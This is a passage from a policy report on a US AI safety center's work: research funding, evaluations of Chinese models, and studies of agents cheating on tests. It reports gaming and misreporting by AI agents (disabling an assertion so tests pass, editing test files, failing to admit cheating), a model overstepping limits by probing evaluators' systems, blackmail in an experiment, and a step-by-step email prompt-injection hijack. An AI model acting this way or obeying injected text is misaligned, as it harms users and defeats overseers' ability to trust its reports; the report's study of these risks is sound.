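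The center's share of the work appears small. It helped to guide the challenges, and GovSignals lists it among more than a dozen government sponsors. But DARPA's programme manager, Matthew Marge, showed slides at a conference on 5 August that describe DARPA as the lead and NSF as the co-lead. Marge (2026), in *Frontier AI for National Security*, gives the center no comparable role. This is consistent with the plan, which had asked only for collaboration, but it makes AI Forge weak evidence of how the center's staff spend their time.

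In late August 2026 the forum's website showed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. By then DARPA had carried out the recommendation only to the extent that it had a programme, a set of questions and people who wanted to answer them.

DARPA then revised the agenda for the second cycle. The new list, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, has nine challenges instead of 15 and adds a fourth area, "AI Assurance", on how to justify continued trust in a system. The control section now covers whether people can "maintain effective authority over agents" as automated AI capabilities grow. One of its three challenges is controlling autonomous research and development.

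That last addition matters for loss of control because a system that does AI research might help build a successor that people understand even less. The page uses the center's new name, CAISSI, gives 23 October as the date for the next schedule, and lists no winners from the first cycle.

### How much money, and how much of it is new

DARPA's June request for information on AI Forge, a new programme, mentioned a cost of $750,000 to $3 million or more per project, with "several" awards a year. In the first cycle, the limit per project was $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads. Computing is extra, and Marge's slides show AI companies contributing credits for the use of their models.

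Those launch documents give no total for the programme, but the project limits allow a rough estimate. Ten awards, which is probably generous for "several", would come to $15 million at the first cycle's limit. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes the Pentagon's request for AI computing in fiscal 2027, which an official linked to the same Action Plan. That request is about 2,000 times the cost of the ten projects. Supercomputers are bound to cost more than academic research, and good research on misalignment can be cheap, but AEI's worry about scale still looks justified.

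Other parts of the plan attracted identifiable funding sooner. By January 2026 the House Science Committee could list up to $100 million from NSF for laboratories that scientists operate remotely with the help of AI, as well as $75 million from NSF and $77 million from the chip company NVIDIA for open AI models for science. The committee's staff also described the plan's recommendation on interpretability, control and robustness, but named no programme or sum for it.

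Some research funding that could be mistaken for a result of the plan comes from earlier decisions. DARPA asked for proposals under *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2024) more than a year before the plan came out, and NSF was already funding research on AI safety.

It is harder to say whether AI Forge added to total federal spending on such research or only redirected it. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan accused the administration of "gutting" NSF while relying on it to deliver much of the plan, including work on trustworthy and interpretable AI. Even with the project limits, universities could end up with less money despite the new programme if NSF cut other grants in the field while it helped to set up AI Forge.

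DARPA argues that public money is needed because companies will not take on these challenges, which have no immediate commercial payoff. Marge wrote on a slide, "The market will not solve this organically." This is probably true of sandboxes for agents that move between levels of classified information, but less clearly true of interpretability or tests for deception, which the large AI companies already work on because they need them for their own products. In those two areas, public money is most useful if it supports people who are free to publish unwelcome findings, and the open-source rule helps a little with that.

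### The strategic plan and the hackathon

The second recommendation depended on a new strategic plan for AI research that the government had already begun to prepare. The previous edition was the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (May 2023). NSF asked the public for ideas for a new one in April 2025, three months before the Action Plan. So when the White House told its science office to publish a new plan, it was adding priorities to work already under way.

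Nine months later, the House Science Committee could still report only that request for information. It is unclear whether the White House science office has completed the plan since then. The delay matters because AI Forge is one programme with a few awards a year, while a strategic plan could direct several agencies to spend on the same subjects. The plan would also be the natural place to specify whether "control" includes misaligned systems.

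The hackathon is the most obscure of the three. The House Science Committee left it out of its account of the plan, and it is unclear whether the agencies ever held it. AI Forge's Pitch Day is not a substitute, because teams there propose research rather than test systems.

Of the three recommendations, the hackathon might have produced evidence soonest. Students with access to an agent and a list of rules could have found out in a weekend which rules it breaks when they get in the way of its task. The results would have been anecdotal, and the phrase "use control" might have led the students to focus on access permissions. But a published list of failures would have given the center demonstrable problems to follow up, at very little cost.

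### Why the military might need aligned systems

The White House wanted this research because soldiers cannot rely on a system that nobody can predict. *Off Target*, published by the Center for a New American Security in March 2026, makes this case in more detail, arguing that misalignment is about to become the main limit on what the military can do with AI.

The paper argues that until recently the models were not good enough for consequential work, so little was lost by restricting them. As they improve, each restriction gives up more usefulness. An intelligence model is more useful if it can see more data, a planning model if it connects to command systems, and a model for cyber operations if it has access to the open internet. Commanders will want to lift the restrictions, but they can do so safely only if they trust the system.

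Ordinary testing will not give them that trust. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let through an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers can look for an error like that by following the program's rules step by step. They can't do this with a neural network, which has no such rules, because its behaviour comes from as many as trillions of numbers set during training.

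CNAS also considers misalignment worse than plain unreliability. Improving a targeting system helps if it is merely inaccurate, but if it has learned to pick the wrong targets, it will find more of them. Its mistakes also tend to go in the same direction, whereas random errors partly cancel out. The fault may stay hidden, possibly until the first day of a war, as long as the learned goal and the intended one lead to the same behaviour.

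War makes that kind of divergence more likely, because it produces unfamiliar situations and an enemy tries to create more of them. Military developers also face a problem that civilian developers mostly avoid. Companies train their models to be honest and harmless, but a military model may have to keep secrets, deceive an adversary or help use force when someone with authority orders it, and never otherwise. Training a model to deceive only on the right occasions is harder than training it not to deceive.

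CNAS admits that some of the evidence comes from contrived experiments. In one Anthropic experiment, leading models discovered that an executive who planned to shut them down was having an affair, and they regularly blackmailed him. Few real deployments would offer such an opportunity. A more worrying result for a buyer is that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, showed signs of suspecting a test in over 80% of cases on some misalignment evaluations, compared with under 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more. A model could therefore pass an acceptance test because it is safe, or only because it recognised the test.

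Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes that reasoning openly includes a plan to deceive. A purchasing office would probably reject such a model. Developers who expect this have a reason to train the model not to write such plans down, but it may go on deceiving anyway. CNAS suggests that for high-stakes uses, buyers need to know what happened during training as well as how the model performs.

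The military could avoid the problem by keeping its restrictions, but only for as long as rivals keep theirs, and according to the paper the pressure is to loosen them. CNAS accepts that AI companies have some commercial reason to fix misalignment themselves, but doubts that companies in a fierce race will take people and computing power away from the next release to do it. Outsiders also have no good way to check whether the companies have done enough.

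A military buyer cares about the systems it buys, but loss of control could begin earlier, with a model that a company is still using only internally. Neither reply addresses this gap in the argument. Oscar Delaney of IAPS had raised the risks from such internal models in July 2025, and found that the Action Plan contained little about transparency from American developers. Better sandboxes from AI Forge would also help with internal models, but only if the companies chose to use them.

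The closest thing to an official answer is the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026, which came out before the paper. In it, the Pentagon called for an "AI-first" force and accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted by CNAS. CNAS takes this to be about the alignment of AI systems and has some sympathy with the urgency. It also attributes the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 partly to different views on how to handle reliability and alignment.

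DARPA, which is part of the same department, held the AI Forge workshop that month. The two positions are compatible if the Pentagon deploys quickly and fixes misalignment as the research comes in. But AI Forge awards run for 12 months and no project was active in late August 2026, so the first finished work is unlikely before autumn 2027.

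## Evaluations of Chinese models

The center released an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, two months after the AI Action Plan directed it to study China's most advanced models and publish its findings. It continued to publish reports on Chinese models until at least mid-August 2026. The reports show what its staff looked for when testing systems regarded with suspicion under its mandate.

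### DeepSeek, September 2025

DeepSeek releases its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run them. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private, and had built the private ones with universities and other agencies.

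The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek for similar results.

The staff called the findings preliminary and limited to the domains they had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, and MeriTalk noted that they did not endorse any model. Lutnick was less cautious, announcing that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

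### How an attacker hijacks an agent

The most alarming numbers came from the security tests, and the best-known of them concerns agent hijacking. The center's staff had worked on this since before the renaming. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, includes an attack in which an agent sends phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link. In an office it might go like this:

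1. A user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. The agent has tools for reading mail, checking the calendar and sending messages.
2. The agent opens the inbox. One message comes from an attacker, and halfway down it tells the agent to write to everybody the user is meeting today, by name, with a link to some "meeting notes".
3. The model receives the user's request and the contents of the inbox as a single input. Nothing in that input reliably separates the user's orders from text that merely looks like an order.
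4. The model follows the attacker's instruction. It looks up the calendar, writes the emails and sends them from the user's account, and the attacker controls the page behind the link.

Each test simulates the inbox and the colleagues. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's task.

For the January study, the staff used AgentDojo, a set of such scenarios from researchers at ETH Zurich, and added others that were more harmful. In one, the agent downloads and runs an unknown program. In another, it sends all of the user's cloud files to a stranger. The staff tested these on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the best models at resisting hijacking.

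The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. The staff and the UK institute then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best of these worked 81% of the time on user tasks that the attackers had not practised on. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five attacker tasks, from 57% with one attempt at each task to 80% with 25.

A hijacking score depends on the attacker's effort as well as the model. An American model that looked safe in one test was hijacked four times out of five in the next.

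### Twelve times as likely

In the DeepSeek evaluation, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on the American frontier models GPT-5 and Opus 4. That ratio excludes gpt-oss, an American model whose weights are public, as DeepSeek's are. gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as any DeepSeek model.

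The ratio appears to come from averaging each side's attack success rates and dividing one average by the other. NIST announced the ratio without the two averages. Averages of 12% and 1% would give the same ratio as 96% and 8%, but a company deciding whether to use the model would want to know which pair was correct.

The press published some of the underlying rates. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that attacks meant to make the agent leak two-factor login codes succeeded 37% of the time with DeepSeek and 4% with the US models, a ratio of about nine. Daily Security Review reports that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts and the leading American model in none, so no ratio can be calculated. The figure of 12 therefore averages over attacks with very different success rates. But the gap is large on both tasks, and a DeepSeek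 agent that gives away login codes in more than a third of attacks is a problem for whoever deploys it.

### Harmful requests and political answers

A jailbreak differs from a hijacking in that the attacker is the user, not an outsider. The user words a request so that the model answers something its developer trained it to refuse. The center's staff took openly malicious requests, applied a common jailbreaking technique and counted how often the models helped. R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests and the American reference models to 8%. Ticong gives slightly different figures, 95–100% against 5–12%, which presumably come from a breakdown of the same tests.

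This evaluation tests safeguards against misuse. A model that helps with nearly every malicious request is dangerous because it is so compliant, and its score does not measure whether it would ever act against its user.

To assess political content, the staff asked questions on topics sensitive to the Chinese government and checked the answers for Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" narratives as the American models did. The announcement again gives only the ratio, so the number for DeepSeek could still be small. The percentages published for the center's next evaluation suggest that the results depend heavily on the language of the question.

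### Kimi K2 Thinking, late 2025

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI tested it that month and published the results on 12 December. It compared the model with GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss and the same three DeepSeek models, using eight capability benchmarks.

The center judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. That judgment fits the results on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where both models scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. It seems to understate the improvement a little on CVE-Bench, another hacking test, where Kimi scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%. Kimi came first overall on one mathematics benchmark, with 93.1% to GPT-5's 91.8%.

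For its political test, the center now reported the average percentage of Party talking points that a model's answers agreed with, and asked the questions in four languages. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, much like R1-0528's, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The staff had expanded the set of questions since September, so they warned against comparing these scores with the earlier ones.

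A difference between a model's answers in Chinese and English is not necessarily a sign of concealment, because the model may have been trained on more propaganda in one language and repeat more of it in that language. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, described research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English, and a study in Nature that found Chinese state media in AI training data. This would not rule out deliberate censorship by Chinese developers, but it means that the American models were not a neutral standard.

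The published evaluation of Kimi has no hijacking or jailbreaking results.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. This evaluation was almost entirely about capability, with nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Some of the scores:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
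|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |

The center combined such scores into one number using item response theory, a method from school testing. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. The staff fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving the five domains equal weight, and plotted the abilities against release dates.

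V4 Pro scored 800 points on the resulting scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were 12 or 13 times as high. V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old, while DeepSeek's own results had put it level with models only two months old.

The results in the table may explain why the two disagreed. V4 Pro nearly matched the leaders on mathematics and on well-known public tests, but fell well behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks are not public. Developers can train towards a public test, intentionally or not. The center had also committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

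The center's staff ran only part of the hacking benchmark on V4 Pro and estimated the rest. They also said their SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputed the center's chart, which showed a growing American lead, and pointed to an index from the research firm Artificial Analysis that showed a fairly steady gap. The Decoder thought the center "likely has its own political agenda".

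### The reports after V4 Pro

As of 24 November 2026, NIST's list of the center's publications had three entries on Chinese models after the one on V4 Pro, covering GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Any halt in the center's public reporting that summer did not immediately extend to Chinese models.

On 17 July, CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, a company founded in Beijing. The results were more favorable than DeepSeek's had been. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June. It performed about as well as an American model from the previous December, and about as well at hacking as one from February.

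CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also has the best description of how the center measures hijacking, which it does with a private benchmark called HijackEval. The agent works in a simulated office, and the attack arrives in an email, a calendar event or a document. The staff tried 31 publicly known attacks on a practice set, chose the one that worked best against each model for each kind of task, and measured its success on new scenarios. This is fairer than using the same attack on every model, because a real attacker would also choose whatever worked.

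None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The staff then used software that repeatedly generates new attacks and refines them against the model being tested. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones, though this test covered only one attacker task.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when the center's staff asked it to build working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) in 10 longer tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

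In that last comparison, the staff tested the American models with their companies' extra filters on, as the public gets them, and GLM-5.2 without any, as somebody would run it at home. They did this to match actual use, but part of the measured difference may come from the filters rather than the models. In any case, anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

A joint report with the UK institute on Kimi K3 followed on 23 July and dealt only with hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

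The network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The institutes still concluded that the model, given initial access, could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own "when directed to do so". Moonshot planned to release the weights within days. A developer cannot switch off downloaded copies of a model, so this finding about capability has some bearing on loss of control. It does not show what the model would do without direction.

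### Trade policy and the American baseline

Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the first report a "political hit piece". Hartford makes uncensored AI models, so he has an interest in the reputation of open ones. But he could point to Lutnick's use of the results to advertise American AI. Axios reported that the results were also used to support the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, a bill in Congress.

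Hartford's complaint was partly about method. He wanted the comparison to include other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, and early American ones such as GPT-3, which he suspected were just as easy to jailbreak. He objected to private benchmarks that outsiders cannot check. He also pointed out that nobody had tested American models for American bias.

Some of these objections are easy to answer. The comparison did include an open-weight American model, gpt-oss, though one model is a small sample. Including GPT-3 might have helped to explain DeepSeek's weakness, which Hartford thinks came simply from spending less on safety training, but a business choosing a model in 2025 was not considering GPT-3. Private benchmarks are hard to check, but they also showed that V4 Pro did worse on tasks that could not have been in its training data.

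Hartford also invited readers to run DeepSeek's weights on their own machines and watch the network traffic, expecting that no data would leave. This answers the concern that the weights spy on users, but not the hijacking result. An agent with an email account sends messages as part of its job, so a hijacked agent can send a login code to an attacker wherever the model runs. The center ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on servers it had set up itself, so those results concern the models rather than the Chinese companies' online services.

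The later reports are also evidence that the center wasn't only trying to discourage people from using Chinese AI. V4 Pro cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and the center listed that among its key findings. It did the same with GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. The measurements look mostly sound, but the choice of what to measure and the way Lutnick promoted the evaluations served trade policy.

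The complaint about bias is harder to dismiss, and it has a consequence that Hartford did not discuss. If American models are the standard, the results show a fault only when Chinese models have more of it. If every leading model from both countries misled its users in 5% of difficult tasks, a comparison would show no difference, and the problem would go unreported.

### What the tests would miss

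The published results cover the following:

| Models | Capability | Hijacking | Harmful requests | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 | Hacking only | No | Hacking only | No |

None of the five reports gives a result for backdoors, although Lutnick named them in his statement as something to look for in adversaries' systems. The absence of a backdoor finding in the DeepSeek report, which Hartford took as good news for DeepSeek, is very weak evidence either way. A backdoor might respond only to a particular phrase or date, and an evaluator who does not know the trigger could run all 19 benchmarks without setting it off. The center may have looked for backdoors and kept the results classified, or it may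 not have had a reliable method.

Misalignment is missing too. The agent that uploaded the price list with no attacker involved could get a perfect score on HijackEval.

The other tests have the same gap. A model that builds an exploit for the center or answers a jailbroken question is doing what it was asked to do. A model that repeats a false claim about Taiwan is misleading the reader, which is closer to deception, but the test only counts such claims. It doesn't show whether the model was trained to hide something or just picked up the claim from its training data. No published test measured whether a model obeyed an order to stop or to accept a correction. The center's staff separately studied models that cheat on evaluations, but that work was not part of the reports on Chinese models.

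A lack of suitable tests does not fully explain this. Anthropic ran simulations in which a model might act on a motive of its own against the user's instructions, for example to protect another AI model or to steer a human colleague. It tested DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 along with American models. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and Moonshot, so the same kind of result would have been more credible from a government laboratory.

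UK AISI, the center's British partner, tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. It found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6, but could not rule out that models behaved differently because they knew they were being tested. The two institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 did not include such a test. The institutes said the way the model was hosted limited which hacking evaluations they could run, and it may have ruled out other kinds of evaluation too.

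## Unwanted behaviour by AI agents in the center's technical work

The center came closest to publicly studying misalignment when it checked its own test scores. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman (December 2025), reported that staff had found in the logs of past evaluations that some agents looked up the answers, switched off a check that stood in their way, or crashed a server they were supposed to break into.

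Hamin and Edelman count it as cheating when a model solves a task by exploiting a gap between what the evaluators want to measure and how they built the test. They distinguish two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives away the answer, such as an online write-up of an old hacking challenge. In grader gaming, it passes the automatic scoring without doing the task. For example, if the scoring program only checks whether a server has gone down, an agent can pass by flooding the server with data, without using the software flaw the task is about.

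### What was in the logs

The center had too many logs for people to read, so the staff built a search tool. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three AI models reviewed each log using a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark and information about the intended solution. Each model gave every suspected case a confidence score from 1 to 10, and the reported results include only cases that averaged at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating. That removed false alarms, but the models may have missed some cheating, so the percentages are lower bounds.

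| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Share of logs (at least) | Models that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | Solution contamination | 0.3% | GPT-5 three times, o3 once |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Solution contamination | 0.1% | o3 twice |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Grader gaming | 0.2% | o4-mini five times |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (hacking) | Grader gaming | 4.8% | Several, including Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o |

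These figures pool all the models that took a benchmark, which hides the differences between them. On SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix real bugs in open-source software, CAISI ran five models once each on 498 tasks, producing 2,490 logs. o4-mini passed five tasks by fitting its code to the tests instead of fixing the bug, and the tool caught none of the other four models doing so. The published rate is therefore 0.2% (five out of 2,490), but o4-mini's own rate was 1% (five out of 498), which matters more to a company using it to fix bugs. o3 twice looked up how somebody else had fixed the bug, a rate of 0.4% for o3 alone and 0.1% for all five models together.

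The 4.8% figure for CVE-Bench has a different weakness. The benchmark had only 15 tasks, and several models found loopholes in the same few, so the figure probably reflects flaws in the tasks as much as misbehaviour by the models.

One of o4-mini's five cases shows why even a low rate could matter. Under certain conditions, the bug triggered an assertion, a line of code that stops the program when something is wrong. o4-mini disabled the assertion and submitted that as its fix, and the tests passed. A user who trusted the result would still have had the bug, but without the warning.

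Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the secret string that counts as the solution to a Cybench challenge, some of them on most of their attempts, and none guessed right. Guessing is fairly innocent. Editing the test files is more worrying, and all five models on SWE-bench Verified did so in at least one task, for example to change the expected output or skip a failing test. These edits never worked, because the scoring system restores the files before it grades the answer.

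All the models the center named as having cheated successfully came from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models were the standard of comparison in its reports on Chinese AI. This suggests that American models were a poor standard of good behaviour. The findings can't be used to rank the models, because the logs covered more American models and an unequal number of attempts. DeepSeek's R1-0528 also guessed answers and edited test files.

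### Cheating as a measurement problem

Hamin and Edelman were interested in cheating because it spoils test results. CAISI's *Background* to the study says the staff did not try to determine whether a model understood, or should have understood, that it was doing something wrong. The evaluator's intent is what matters for a valid measurement. The staff called models' willingness to violate the spirit of a user's instructions a "separate and important issue" and did not discuss it further.

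This approach avoids guessing at a model's motives, which are hard to establish. A log of an agent fetching the answer from a website also demonstrates a risk about as clearly as possible, so the work fits easily within Lutnick's mandate. The work has some value for safety too, because cheating puts obedient models at a disadvantage. If two agents are equally skilled and only one follows the rules, the other scores higher, and a buyer who relies on the scores will choose the one that cheats.

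It was also a fair way to treat these logs, because the center had given the models poor instructions. CAISI acknowledges in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that the Cybench prompt did not forbid models to look up solutions, and that the CVE-Bench prompt did not require them to use the specified flaw. A model that crashed the server used means that nobody intended, which is a mild case of misalignment, but it broke no stated rule, unlike the agent that uploaded the price list.

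The main drawback is that the headline figures leave out most of the behaviour relevant to loss of control. A failed attempt to cheat leaves the score correct. But an agent that edits the tests and fails only because the scoring system restores them has shown much the same tendency as one that succeeds.

The center now runs its coding evaluations offline and lets agents in its hacking evaluations reach only approved websites and software packages. These restrictions make the scores more accurate, but they also prevent the evaluations from revealing whether an agent would look up answers online. Agents will probably have internet access when they work for customers.

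The center rewrote its prompts to make the rules explicit. In the new CVE-Bench prompt, it tells the model to exploit the described flaw and warns that crashing the server by other means counts as failure, so a model that still does this has disobeyed an instruction. The center also recommends checking logs for broken rules, so it has most of what it needs for a simple test of misalignment. It would still have to count each model's violations, including failed attempts, and publish the counts.

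In earlier work that the center cites, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that no model could solve honestly, so any pass meant the model had cheated. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. These rates are higher than the center's 0.2% at least partly because the tasks were impossible. A model that can fix the bug has little reason to tamper with the tests, so solvable tasks reveal less about what it does when honest work fails.

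### Newer models in British tests

The models in the center's study date from 2024 and 2025. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, covers five later models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview. The institute gave them hacking tasks with a defined scope and written rules, and used an AI monitor to search the logs. All five sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to.

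The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating as 14.1%. This is not comparable with the center's percentages, because UK AISI counted attempts and the center counted successes. UK AISI also defines cheating differently, as going outside the scope of the task or breaking the rules to reach a goal by a shortcut. This definition concerns the model's conduct, so it is much closer to misalignment than the center's, which concerns whether the score is valid.

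In one test, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model should have reported that it could not do the task, but it kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. The model did no damage, but UK AISI thought the attempt could have succeeded if its systems had been less secure.

When UK AISI asked the models what they had done, the models did not reliably admit to the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of those answers may have been honest misunderstandings of the rules. That explanation is less plausible in a few other cases, where a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. More often, the models did not mention the cheating in their reasoning, so the institute concluded that neither a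 model's own account nor its reasoning is enough to detect it.

More capable models did not cheat more often in these tests. UK AISI inferred that cheating depends a lot on how developers train their models, which is mildly encouraging because developers can change their training. But others had reported this kind of behaviour more than a year earlier, and models still showed it. The institute also expects the same rate of cheating to do more harm as models get better at cheating. A week later, its security team discovered that agents in another hacking test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

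The British institute took up the issue that the center had set aside as separate. It too wanted valid scores, and it reviews logs by hand before publishing results. But it opened its account by asking whether people can trust a model to do what they intended, and it discussed what cheating could mean in military decisions and in AI safety research, where the quality of the work is hard to check.

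### Attackers in the joint work of 2025

The center's best-known work with American companies in 2025 was about attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic both described it on 12 September.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the center's staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and a computer on a user's behalf. At first they thought other protections would stop an attacker from exploiting the flaws. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, and the whole sequence worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken over the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on any website where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

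The speed of that repair helps explain why a small agency would prefer work on security flaws to work on an AI agent's tendency to cheat, which nobody can fix in a day. A security flaw is in a specific place, and the staff can point to a result once engineers have fixed it.

The center and UK AISI worked with Anthropic to test the filters meant to stop malicious users from getting dangerous help from the company's models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found several ways to disguise a harmful request. One was serious enough that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of only fixing that flaw.

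Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic described a test of what its models do when nobody is attacking or misusing them. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) likewise presented CAISI's work with them as protecting the private sector from security risks, "including malicious cyber actors". It cited the AI Action Plan as the source of the assignment.

Lack of access was probably not the obstacle. Anthropic gave the government testers early versions of its safeguards, internal documentation, and models with no protection, so they could have checked how often an agent breaks a rule to make its task easier. Some of the joint work would incidentally help against misaligned agents too, since limits on what a hijacked agent can reach also apply to one that goes wrong by itself.

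### The model on an official list of threats

On 8 January 2026, five weeks after the cheating study, the center named misaligned models as a security risk. CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked companies, researchers and anyone else with relevant experience how to make agents secure. It listed three kinds of risk that are new with AI:

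1. Attackers can feed a model hostile data, either during training or while it is working. Agent hijacking belongs here.
2. Somebody may have put a backdoor into the model on purpose.
3. A model that nobody has compromised may still threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data and systems. The center's examples are "models that exhibit specification gaming or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives".

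Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, as o4-mini did with the assertion. The third item also describes the case of the price-list agent, in which a confidential file left the company without an attacker or a backdoor. NIST wrote in its announcement of the request that models may take actions that harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

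Lutnick's statement does not mention this kind of behaviour. The center addresses it by treating the agent as a possible source of a security breach, whatever the cause, and security is clearly within the center's mandate. The request does not indicate whether anyone at the Commerce Department considered this too broad a reading of the mandate.

The rest of the document gives the idea less weight. The opening summary, which is all many people will have read, mentions hijacking, backdoor attacks and "other exploits". None of the numbered questions is specifically about misaligned objectives.

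Some of the questions would still draw out useful answers. The center asked how people approve an agent's important actions, how they can undo unwanted ones, and how to limit the environment an agent works in. It also asked whether the risks differ between models a company has released and those it uses only internally. This matters because loss of control could begin with an unreleased model. The center included models that misbehave on their own in its request, but told respondents to leave out people who use agents to carry out cyberattacks. Most of its published testing is about that kind of danger.

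### What the respondents made of it

The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026) counted more than 80 substantive replies. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks.

A group at Princeton University predicted in its reply that most others would concentrate on attacks and backdoors, and some did. Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) compares planting instructions in an agent to "reflexive control", a Cold War technique for tricking an opponent into acting against its own interests. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for digital identity, argued that nobody could answer the center's questions properly without dealing with how agents prove who they are. Such proof is useful whatever the threat. It would help a company find out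 which agent had sent a file, but it wouldn't explain why the agent had sent it.

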